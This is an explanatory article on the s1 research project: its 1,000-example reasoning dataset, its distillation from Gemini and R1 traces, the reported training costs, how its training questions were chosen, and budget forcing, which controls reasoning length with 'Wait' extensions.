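# s1: simple test-time scaling with 1,000 training examples and budget forcing

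## What is s1, and what did it cost to train?

s1 is a small research project in artificial intelligence that produced a language model, a set of 1,000 training examples and a method for controlling how long a model reasons before it answers. Ten researchers, led from Stanford University and the University of Washington, described all three in *s1* (2025), a paper they posted on 31 January 2025. A peer-reviewed version by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The press took up the work mainly for its price, which most outlets put at under $50 and at least one put at $6.

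A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a model that answers a hard problem immediately can use only a few tokens' worth of computation on it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the number of tokens in it, called thinking tokens, serves as the measure of how much computation went into the question. Test-time scaling means improving a model's answers by using more computation when the model is run rather than during training.

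OpenAI brought the idea to wide notice on 12 September 2024, when it announced a reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that earn a reward. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with more computation, both in training and in thinking time per question.

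The s1 team also used three of the tests from that announcement. AIME24 consists of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifier for the US mathematics olympiad. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, generally easier than AIME24's, from a larger collection called MATH. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI reported these scores, in per cent, for a single attempt at each question. GPT-4o was its leading model without a long reasoning trace.

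| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The gain on AIME is the most striking, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences in score mean little.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison was unhappy about the decision to hide the traces. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers training on reasoning it had paid for.

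Training on another model's reasoning is a form of distillation. A developer collects reasoning traces from a strong model, the teacher, and uses them for supervised fine-tuning of a weaker one, the student. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model on example texts. At every position in a text, it adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The student doesn't have to find good lines of reasoning by trial and error, but the developer needs access to the teacher's traces, and o1's were hidden.

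One such teacher, the reasoning model R1, became available for anyone to download on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it eleven days before the s1 paper. In early tests, R1 matched o1 on certain tasks in chemistry, mathematics and coding, and it cost users about one-thirtieth as much, according to the Human Progress news report *China’s Cheap, Open AI Model DeepSeek Thrills Scientists*. DeepSeek also published an account of R1's training, which again centred on large-scale reinforcement learning.

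Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get both strong reasoning and test-time scaling. They fine-tuned a capable open model on 1,000 difficult and varied questions, each paired with a reasoning trace from a stronger model. They then controlled how long the model thinks with budget forcing, which either ends its reasoning at a set number of tokens or prevents the model from ending it and appends "Wait".

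### The training run

The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free, downloadable 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already trained it from scratch on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then taught it to follow instructions. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a Google model that displayed its reasoning, as the teacher. They collected Gemini's reasoning traces for 59,029 questions and kept 1,000 as a dataset named s1K. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on s1K produced s1-32B.

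Each example in s1K consists of a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, in that order, with a special marker between the trace and the answer. According to the training appendix in *s1*, the team went through the 1,000 examples five times in batches of 16, which made 63 batches per pass and 315 updates to the model in total. They computed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the traces and answers. The model doesn't need to learn to write questions, since users supply them. The whole run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs).

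Of the training settings, the maximum length of a training example had the largest visible effect. The team trained one model with every example cut off at 4,096 tokens and another on whole examples. s1K contains about 4.7 million tokens, or 4,700 per example on average, so the cutoff removed the end of many examples. The model trained on cut examples solved 30.0% of AIME24 and used about 20,700 thinking tokens per problem. The model trained on whole examples solved 50.0% and used about 7,000.

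Shorter training texts lead the model to write longer ones because the answer comes at the end of each example. When the length limit cuts off a trace, the model isn't trained on the marker that ends the thinking or the answer that follows, so from that example it learns only to continue reasoning. Complete examples also train it to move from reasoning to an answer, which makes it more likely to do so in use and shortens its traces.

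The difference in accuracy is six problems, nine solved against fifteen, which is too small to rely on heavily. The threefold difference in length is much less likely to be due to chance. Longer outputs also cost more, since whoever runs the model pays for every token it generates.

### What 26 minutes cost

Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 6.9 GPU-hours, which the team rounds to 7. The dollar figures are less certain because the paper's main text and training appendix give GPU time but no price.

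The "under $50" figure comes from a TechCrunch article, reproduced in Kowatek's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘reasoning’ model*. TechCrunch credited the figure to the paper. The article also gives a better figure from Niklas Muennighoff himself, who said he could rent the necessary computing for about $20.

The $6 figure began as a guess by the blogger Tim Kellogg. On 3 February 2025, Kellogg summarised the paper in a Bluesky thread, *s1* (2025), and after giving the hardware and training time added "so what, ~$6?" Willison's *S1* relayed Kellogg's notes but dropped the question mark, giving the cost as "just $6". By 24 March, Lungo's *For a fistful of dollars* (2025) was attributing the claim to the researchers. Dividing each figure by 6.9 GPU-hours gives the hourly H100 rental price it assumes.

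| Published figure | Where it came from | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | Kellogg's guess | $0.87 |
| about $20 | Muennighoff, speaking to TechCrunch | $2.88 |
| under $50 | TechCrunch | under $7.21 |

Muennighoff's $20 estimate is the one to use, because he worked on the project and was giving a rental price. "Under $50" is only a loose upper bound on it. Kellogg's guess would require renting an H100 for less than a third of the hourly rate Muennighoff had in mind. Even the $20 is hypothetical, since the team did at least some of its computing on a Stanford cluster, and it covers only a single training run. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) said the model took about $20 worth of hardware "to develop", but development costs much more than one training run.

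### What the figure leaves out

By far the biggest omission is the pretraining of Qwen. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For s1-32B, with 4.7 million tokens seen five times, this gives

6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Over 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, that is about 180 trillion operations per second for each GPU. This is well within an H100's capacity, so the estimate is at least consistent with the reported time. Muennighoff and colleagues say only that Qwen's pretraining covered "trillions of tokens". By the same rule, each trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²³ operations, more than 40,000 times as many as all of s1's fine-tuning. At Muennighoff's rental price and the same efficiency, each trillion tokens would cost about $850,000. The actual cost may differ a good deal, but it would still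 be far more than the $20 for fine-tuning s1.

Gemini's share is smaller but still many times larger than the training run's own data. Its 59,029 traces averaged about 3,600 thinking tokens, or some 210 million in total, and the team discarded nearly all of them. Google offered the model free within daily limits, so the researchers may have paid little or nothing for the traces, while Google bore the expense of generating them.

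To choose the 1,000 questions, the team also had to run other models on the full collection and have Claude, an Anthropic model, grade their attempts. It then ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe to see what it contributes. One of these trained on all 59,000 examples and took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the run that produced s1-32B. At Muennighoff's price, that experiment alone would cost over $1,100. None of the published figures includes the time of ten researchers.

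TMTPost's *Stanford Researchers Use Qwen AI Model to Train Model Comparable to DeepSeek* (2025) reported on 7 February that a controversy had followed the discovery that the team had not trained s1 from scratch, although the paper names its base model. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the researchers had fine-tuned its Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The company also said s1 performed comparably to o1 and R1 in coding, but the paper's three main benchmarks cannot support that claim because they cover mathematics and science.

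How much this discredits the low figure depends on the comparison. Lungo's article compared s1's $6 and 7 GPU-hours with $6 million and 2.7 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3, the general model on which R1 is built, but conceded that the two were not equivalent because DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* objected more bluntly that s1 "piggybacked" on Gemini's training, and that copying existing models cheaply is no evidence that anyone can build better ones cheaply. TechCrunch also distinguished between re-creating a capability and advancing it.

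These critics are right about the comparison with V3, and a reader who took "$50" as the price of building a reasoning model from scratch was misled. But given a capable open model and a supply of good traces, turning that model into a reasoning model costs about $20 in computing. Others can repeat this step because the team released the model, the data and the code. It is fairer to compare s1 with other projects that also started from an existing model. Researchers at Berkeley had made a reasoning model by distillation a month earlier for around $450. DeepSeek's own figure for R1, about $300,000 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, also covers only the training that DeepSeek added on top of V3. That training produced a model that can serve as a teacher, which s1's recipe needs but cannot produce. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by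 copying the outputs of other companies' models.

The economic think tank Bruegel (2025) saw a similar pattern across the industry that March. Spending was moving from pretraining towards fine-tuning and the computation used to answer users' queries, and developers were increasingly extracting knowledge from one model to build another. On that view, s1's $20 excludes the costs others had already paid and shows how little a newcomer has to add.

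### Google's terms

Google's terms may not permit using Gemini to train a model like s1. The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* pointed out that they forbid customers to use Gemini to "develop models that compete with" Google's own. The rule predates s1. It appeared in the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and remains in the 2026 version in nearly the same words. The clause does not define "compete", so it is debatable whether a free research model competes with a commercial service. TechCrunch and The Verge both asked Google for comment, but neither article includes a response.

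Google now describes distillation in general as a breach of its terms and theft of intellectual property, Android Authority reports, and cites a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* explains that such campaigns particularly target a model's "reasoning steps". There is no sign that Google had s1 in mind, but the s1 team also collected Gemini's reasoning, by sending it 59,029 questions. Their project differs from the campaigns Google complains of more in its openness and purpose than in its technique.

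DeepSeek's R1 offered a way around the problem. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence expressly allows people to train new models on its outputs, and anyone who downloads the weights can generate traces without going through the company. The s1 team later had R1 answer the same 1,000 questions, and used the results to create a second dataset, s1K-1.1, and a second model, s1.1. The new traces didn't come from Google's Gemini, but the selection of questions still depended on it, because the team had used the length of Gemini's traces to help decide which questions were hard enough to keep.

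## How were the 1,000 examples chosen, and did the choice matter?

The s1 team filtered a large pool of questions in several steps to get s1K, a small set meant to be clean, hard and varied. In their experiments, a model trained on s1K did better than one trained on 1,000 random questions and about as well as one trained on the whole pool. Later researchers have confirmed that training on 1,000 examples can improve a model a lot. They have had more mixed results from selecting questions carefully, and have found that results depend heavily on which model writes the reasoning traces.

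### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The 59,029 questions came from 16 sources. More than half (30,660) came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and 11,999 came from MATH, the source of MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues added science olympiads, standardised tests and two small sets of their own: 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, and 23 brain-teasers of the kind used in trading-firm interviews. They removed any question that overlapped with their three tests.

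| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect from 16 sources | 59,029 |
| Drop questions where the Gemini service returned an error | 54,116 |
| Drop questions with formatting faults, such as missing images | 51,581 |
| Drop questions that either of two Qwen models could solve | 24,496 |
| Sample by field and trace length | 1,000 |

The Qwen filter removed 27,085 questions, far more than the two steps before it. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Claude checked their answers against reference solutions. If either model was right, the team discarded the question as probably too easy. Using two models reduced the chance of keeping an easy question just because one model got it wrong.

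Claude also sorted the questions into fields, using a standard index of mathematical subjects that also covers some other sciences. The sampling (Algorithm 1 in the paper) then had two stages. The first took 384 questions outright. These were the AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, plus the MATH questions it had answered correctly using more than 5,600 thinking tokens.

The second stage filled the other 616 places one at a time. For each place, the algorithm picked a field at random, ranked the questions left in it from the longest Gemini trace to the shortest, and drew one with a weight of 2^(−rank). Trace length was used as a measure of difficulty, on the assumption that harder problems take more thinking.

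Suppose a field has three questions, with traces of 9,000, 5,000 and 2,000 tokens. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8, so their chances of being drawn are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. These chances depend only on the order of the trace lengths, so the first question would have the same chance if its trace were 90,000 tokens long. Once the first question is drawn, the other two move up a rank, and their chances in the next draw from that field become 2/3 and 1/3.

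In a field with hundreds of questions, each draw has about a 97% chance of picking one of the five longest traces, so the procedure comes close to taking the longest traces in each field. Every field is equally likely to be chosen, so a small field contributes about as many questions as a large one until it runs out. The finished set covers 50 fields.

The paper is inconsistent about where the 384 questions came from. In the main text, they come from the 51,581 questions that passed the format checks, but Algorithm 1 starts from the 24,496 that neither Qwen model solved. If the main text is right, s1K may include questions that s1's base model could already answer.

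Claude graded only 53.6% of Gemini's traces in s1K as correct. The team kept the rest because it wanted to capture the process of reasoning, not only correct solutions. Most of the errors must be in the second stage. All 384 questions from the first stage had correct answers, so if the two rounds of grading agreed, only about 152 of the other 616 had correct answers, or one in four. That is not so surprising, since two Qwen models had failed these questions and they had taken Gemini longest.

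### The team's own test of the selection

To test whether the selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same base model on four other datasets: 1,000 examples chosen at random from the pool, 1,000 spread evenly across fields without regard to difficulty, the 1,000 with the longest traces, and the full 59,000. The table gives each model's score in per cent and, in brackets, a 95% confidence interval for its difference from s1K in percentage points.

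| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

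The clear gaps are on AIME24, where the model trained on s1K answered 15 of 30 questions correctly, compared with 11 for the random set and 8 for the diverse set. For the longest traces, the confidence interval for the difference from s1K just reaches zero on AIME24 and narrowly excludes it on MATH500. No difference is clear on GPQA Diamond, where the longest traces scored two points higher than s1K.

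Training on all 59,000 examples took far more compute than training on s1K, and the resulting model solved only one more AIME24 problem. The two models' scores were not statistically distinguishable on any of the three tests. But the confidence interval for the AIME24 difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool, so the full pool could have a substantial advantage that a 30-problem exam is too small to detect.

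Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that combining quality, difficulty and diversity is "key" to training on so few examples. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because each of the small alternatives keeps one criterion and drops the others. We therefore can't tell how much s1K would lose if only the diversity criterion or only the Qwen filter were removed. A random 1,000 from the 24,496 hard questions would have been a much more informative comparison than a random 1,000 from the whole pool.

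The 384 questions from the first stage are a bigger problem. Old AIME papers and GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set make up only 1,238 of the 59,029 questions in the pool, so a random 1,000 would contain about 21 of them. The team deliberately included the ones that Gemini got right, along with long MATH problems. More than a third of s1K therefore comes from the same three families of questions as the tests. None of the test questions appear in s1K, but practice on old AIME papers might well help with a new one, however difficult or diverse the questions are. The team did not train a model on the 384 alone, or on s1K without them.

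The confidence intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. The team calculated them by resampling the test questions 10,000 times, which accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test. Repeating the training run or drawing a different random 1,000 examples would also change the scores by an unknown amount.

### Changing the teacher

s1.1 differs from s1-32B only in being trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the traces. Without budget forcing, they scored as follows, in percent.

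| Model | Teacher | AIME24 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

On AIME 2025, another set of 30 problems, changing the teacher raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, a larger gain than switching from random questions to s1K produced on AIME24. This suggests that the traces matter at least as much as the questions, although a comparison of only two models can't prove it.

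Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, made a better comparison by varying both the questions and the traces. They selected a new set of 1,000 questions from s1's pool and compared it with s1K and a random 1,000 that apparently had the same mix of question types. They trained on each set with Gemini's traces and with R1's. These are the average scores over the same four tests.

| Questions | Gemini traces | R1 traces |
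|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| s1K | 56.5 | 65.4 |
| AIR's selection | 54.8 | 67.1 |

Switching the teacher from Gemini to R1 added 12.2 points for the random questions and 9.0 for s1K. Using s1K instead of random questions added 8.6 points with Gemini's traces and 5.4 with R1's. So the choice of questions mattered less with the better teacher, and random questions with R1's traces beat s1K with Gemini's. With R1 as teacher, s1K's remaining lead came mainly from six of the 60 AIME problems, and the random set was slightly ahead on MATH500. The s1K scores in this table match those the s1 team had already published, so they are probably not an independent replication.

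AIR selects examples automatically. It first identifies attention heads, small components of a language model, that copy information from earlier in a text. It then disables the top 5% of them in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and selects the examples on which the model's error rises most in relative terms. Liu and colleagues say AIR beats s1K on all four tests when R1 is the teacher, but the scores they report are tied on both AIMEs. Still, without manual curation, AIR did about as well as s1K.

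They also improved the results without changing the examples. Doubling the training weight of the 20% of reasoning steps that depended most on those heads raised the AIME24 score from 56.7% to 66.7%, a gain of three problems. Doubling the weight of randomly chosen steps made no difference.

Teachers can differ far more than Gemini and R1 did. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer the same 1,000 random mathematics questions, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set of traces. The student's average over four mathematics tests ranged from 14.5% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as teacher to 43.6% with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. With Qwen3.6-27B, a newer Alibaba model, it was 14.7%.

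Jin and colleagues think students learn best from teachers whose wording is familiar to them. When they had each teacher restate problems in its own words, the restatements most predictable to the untrained student generally came from the better teachers. This explanation is plausible, but six teachers aren't many. The results may also reflect their decision to cut off every trace at 16,384 tokens. A teacher that writes very long traces would have left more of them unfinished, and the s1 team's experiment with shortened examples suggests that unfinished traces make poor training material.

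### Do selected questions beat random ones?

Within days of s1's release, Ye and colleagues released LIMO, a model often cited alongside it. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 817 hand-picked mathematics examples and reached 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500, close to s1.1. This is good evidence that s1's result was not a fluke and that a few hundred examples can be enough. It doesn't show that careful selection was necessary, because LIMO's examples were also carefully selected.

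*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with several other ways of choosing 1,000 examples from OpenThoughts-Math, a set of 56,370 mathematics questions with traces from R1. The student was again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The paper's own method averaged 43.9% (± 2.1) and random selection 43.1% (± 3.2), which is no real difference. Random selection also beat three of the four rival methods. The best and worst ways of choosing questions differed by about five points, while the best and worst of the six teachers differed by 29 points on the same four tests.

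Selection did better in medicine. The same Qwen model averaged 55.1% over ten tests when trained on 1,000 random examples from a set of 23,493 medical questions. It averaged 56.6% with a set that other researchers had filtered for difficulty and diversity, much as in s1, and 57.7% with Jin and colleagues' method. Even 250 examples chosen by their method (55.9%) did slightly better than 2,000 random ones (55.7%). With a Llama model, however, the s1-style set did worse than random selection, mainly because the score dropped sharply on one of the ten tests.

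In both fields the "random" examples came from pools that had already been filtered. The medical set excluded every question that Qwen's 7-billion- or 32-billion-parameter model could answer, which is the difficulty filter s1 used, and kept only traces with correct answers. OpenThoughts-Math was also extensively filtered. These results are closer to the comparison missing from the s1 paper, a random draw from questions already known to be hard. In mathematics they suggest that further refinement adds little after a rough filter. The results can't show how much the rough filter itself contributes.

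### Why might 1,000 examples be enough?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, so it could already reason and fine-tuning "just activates" that ability. They compare this to the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" from *LIMA* (2023), which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. In that paper, Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples could be enough to teach a pretrained model to respond as users prefer. The s1 team extends the idea from presentation to reasoning.

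s1's own results give some support for this. The base model already solved 84.0% of MATH500 and 8 of the 30 AIME24 problems. Fine-tuning raised the AIME24 figure to 15, even though nearly half the training traces were wrong. The model seems unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them, but it could have learned to work at length and check its steps.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that, for a fixed number of training updates, training many times on a small set of long reasoning traces works better than training fewer times on a larger set. This held for every model, benchmark and data source in the study. s1 used 315 updates to make five passes over 1,000 examples, and the same number of updates could have covered about 5,000 different examples once. If a model only needs to activate something it already has, it makes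 sense that more variety would add little. But the researchers say they don't understand why repetition helps, and the best dataset size varied with the model and the data.

The results on teachers are harder to reconcile with the activation hypothesis. If fine-tuning simply activated an existing ability, any competent traces should work about equally well, yet the choice of teacher made a threefold difference to Jin and colleagues' student. It may be that traces activate the ability only if their style is familiar enough to the student, which would fit Jin and colleagues' own explanation. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. None of these experiments tested the hypothesis directly by pretraining models on different amounts of reasoning and then fine-tuning them all on the same 1,000 examples.

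### Where more data still helps

Training on more examples did not always produce better results. The s1 paper compares its models, trained on 1,000 examples, with two others trained on 17,000 each. Sky-T1, trained on traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, scored 43.3% on AIME24, below s1-32B. Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from R1, scored 63.3%. That was two more problems solved than s1.1, which used 1,000 traces from the same teacher, but s1.1 scored higher on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond.

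DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on 800,000 examples. The s1 team listed that model at 72.6% on AIME24, far above both of its own models, and left open whether 1,000 examples could match it. Liu and colleagues give the same model only 58.3%, which would put it level with s1.1. On the other three tests, DeepSeek's model and s1.1 are within two points of each other, so whether the extra 799,000 examples helped much depends heavily on which AIME24 figure is right.

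The evidence of gains beyond 1,000 examples is clearer for smaller models. In *From Weeks to Hours*, 5,000 mathematics examples matched an OpenThoughts set of 89,000, and 7,500 beat it by 2.5 points. The smaller sets had QwQ-32B as their teacher and the larger one had R1, so the sets differed in more than size, but going from 5,000 to 7,500 examples did help. Returns diminished sooner in medicine, where increasing the selected set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples raised the average only from 57.7% to 58.0%.

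## How does budget forcing work, and what did the authors measure?

Budget forcing controls how long s1-32B thinks by using the delimiter that separates the reasoning trace from the answer in its training examples. The model learned from those examples to generate the delimiter when it is about to answer. The software that runs the model can therefore insert the delimiter early to end the thinking, or delete it when it appears to prolong the thinking. Neither step requires further training.

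### Ending and extending the thinking

The cap sets a maximum number of thinking tokens. If the cap is 2,000 and the model reaches it in the middle of a calculation, the software adds the end-of-thinking delimiter to the text. A language model continues whatever text it has, and after the delimiter the likely continuation is an answer, so s1-32B gives its best guess. Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes added "Final Answer:" as well, because a model that has to stop early may otherwise go on reasoning in its answer.

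The extension makes the model think for longer. In the team's released code, the program stops the model when it generates the delimiter, replaces the delimiter with "Wait" and has the model continue from the whole text. The user chooses how many times this happens, within a total of 32,000 thinking tokens. The team describes the extension as a way to enforce a minimum amount of thinking, but its main experiments fixed only the number of "Wait"s, and the model could write a little or a lot after each one.

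In the team's example, s1-32B gets the question "How many r in raspberry?" It works through the word, concludes there are two, and generates the delimiter, which the software replaces with "Wait". The model then goes back to the question, finds the letter in first, seventh and eighth place, and changes its answer to three. "Wait" probably has this effect because it usually comes before a second thought in ordinary writing.

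The software adds "Wait" without checking whether the answer is right, so the extra reasoning can lead the model away from a correct answer. Adding "Wait" improves overall accuracy only if the model fixes more mistakes than it introduces.

The cap is useful even when saving computation isn't the goal, because reasoning models sometimes get stuck. With a cap of about 30,000 tokens and no extensions, s1-32B answered two more questions correctly on MATH500 and two more on GPQA Diamond than it did with no cap. The team attributes this to the cap forcing the model to guess when it would otherwise repeat itself forever. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent releases of vLLM, a program for running language models, include such a cap as an option. The report used it on small Qwen reasoning models that sometimes never stopped thinking, with a limit of 32,000 tokens that it calls arbitrary.

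### Three measures

The team compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling how long a model thinks. For each method they ran AIME24 several times, asking for a different amount of thinking each time, and calculated three measures. In the formulas below, A is the set of runs, |A| is the number of runs, a and b are the average numbers of thinking tokens in two of those runs, and f(a) is the accuracy of the run that used a tokens.

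Control = (1/|A|) × Σ I(a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max)

Here I equals 1 if a run stays between its minimum and maximum, and 0 otherwise. Control is therefore the share of runs that stayed within their limits. The team usually set only a maximum.

Scaling = the mean of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs with b > a

The scaling metric is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens, calculated over every pair of runs, so five runs give ten pairs. It is positive if longer thinking tends to go with better answers.

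Performance = max f(a)

Performance is the best accuracy the method reached in any run.

For one of the alternatives to budget forcing, the team trained a model on examples whose prompts stated a limit, such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", and tested it with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. The model used between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens on average, whichever limit the prompt stated. It kept within the two highest limits and exceeded the other three, so its control score was 2/5, or 40%.

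Budget forcing scores 100% on control by construction, since the software cuts off the thinking at the cap. Not having to rely on the model to stay under the cap is a practical advantage, but the score does not measure how good the model's answers are after the cutoff.

### Why the alternatives did worse

The team tested three kinds of prompt instruction. A token instruction states a maximum number of tokens, a step instruction states a maximum number of reasoning steps, and a class instruction specifies only whether to think for a short or long time. They also tested rejection sampling, which generates complete attempts at a question until one is short enough. All the results are for AIME24.

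| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Token instruction | 40% | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token instruction with cap | 100% | 13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Step instruction | 60% | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Step instruction with cap | 100% | 6 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Class instruction | 50% | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |

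Telling the model how many tokens it could use failed because it couldn't count them, even after training on examples with limits. Enforcing a cap kept the model within the limit and made the slope of accuracy against thinking tokens positive, but the best score stayed at 40.0%.

Steps should be easier to count, so the team split the training traces into steps at blank lines and had the model write how many it had left. Counting down had worked better than counting up in early trials. The model sometimes counted past zero into negative numbers. Even when the software forced it to stop at zero, it compensated for a lower limit by writing longer steps, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. The countdown also used about six tokens per step.

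For the class instruction, the team added a sentence to each question asking for either short or long thinking. The model thought longer and was more accurate when asked for long thinking than for short, but it thought longest with no instruction. The team counted "long" as a success only if it produced more thinking than no instruction did, so the method scored one out of two on control.

Rejection sampling controls length perfectly because it discards every attempt that is too long. But it can take many tries, with the team needing an average of 655 per question to get attempts under 3,500 tokens. Surprisingly, accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that attempts tend to be short when the model finds the right approach immediately, and long when it makes mistakes and backtracks. In one problem they examined, the attempt under 4,000 tokens used the correct method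 from the start, while the one under 8,000 kept backtracking and got the answer wrong.

The rejection sampling result is consistent with the results for budget forcing. Rejection sampling selects among attempts that the model ended by itself, so their length partly reflects how well they were going. Budget forcing instead changes the length of a given attempt. Short attempts can be more accurate on average even if extra thinking would improve many of the long ones.

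The scaling column deserves less weight than the other two. Muennighoff and colleagues give no unit for it, so the values are useful only for comparing methods. The highest value, 25 for the class instruction, is the slope between only two runs. The five token-instruction runs had such similar lengths that a difference of one or two solved problems between neighbouring runs makes the slope very steep, so the −24 may be little more than noise.

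The scores in the performance column aren't directly comparable either, because budget forcing's 56.7% includes extensions with "Wait", which none of the other methods received. Without them, s1-32B scored 50.0%, still better than any alternative. The token and step instructions also required separate models trained on altered examples, which may explain some of their shortfall.

### What "Wait" added

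To test several strings, the team deleted the delimiter twice on each question, each time adding a string or nothing. These are the scores in per cent.

| Extension | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Twice, no string | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Twice, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Twice, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

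"Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME24 problem, and their scores on the other two tests are identical. Whether any string was added made a larger difference. Deleting the delimiter without a replacement lowered the number of correct answers by 14 on MATH500 and by five on GPQA Diamond. Making the model write more did not help by itself, so the words that start the extra thinking seem to matter, though the experiment gives little reason to prefer "Wait" in particular.

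Four extensions with "Wait" raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17 out of 30. The published abstract rounds the higher score to 57%. If exactly two answers changed and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would improve by luck one time in four. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, or from 8 problems to 11. Luck is a less likely explanation because the score rose on both exams, but the team tried several numbers of extensions, and these are the best results.

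The gain on the AIMEs disappeared with s1.1, the model trained on R1's traces. It solved 17 problems on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025 with or without "Wait". On the larger tests, adding "Wait" raised its score slightly, from 94.4% to 95.4% on MATH500 (five more correct answers) and from 60.6% to 63.6% on GPQA Diamond (six more). Perhaps the model had already learned from R1's traces to do the checking that "Wait" prompts, but the team did not test this.

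Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that extensions stop helping. Accuracy on AIME24 had levelled off by six extensions, and a model that cannot end its thinking may start repeating itself. They suggest rotating through different strings, penalising repeated words or choosing tokens more randomly. The context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, would still limit thinking. s1-32B's window holds 32,768 tokens, and the model used about 7,000 thinking tokens per AIME24 problem without extensions, so it could think for at most four or five times as long on a typical problem.

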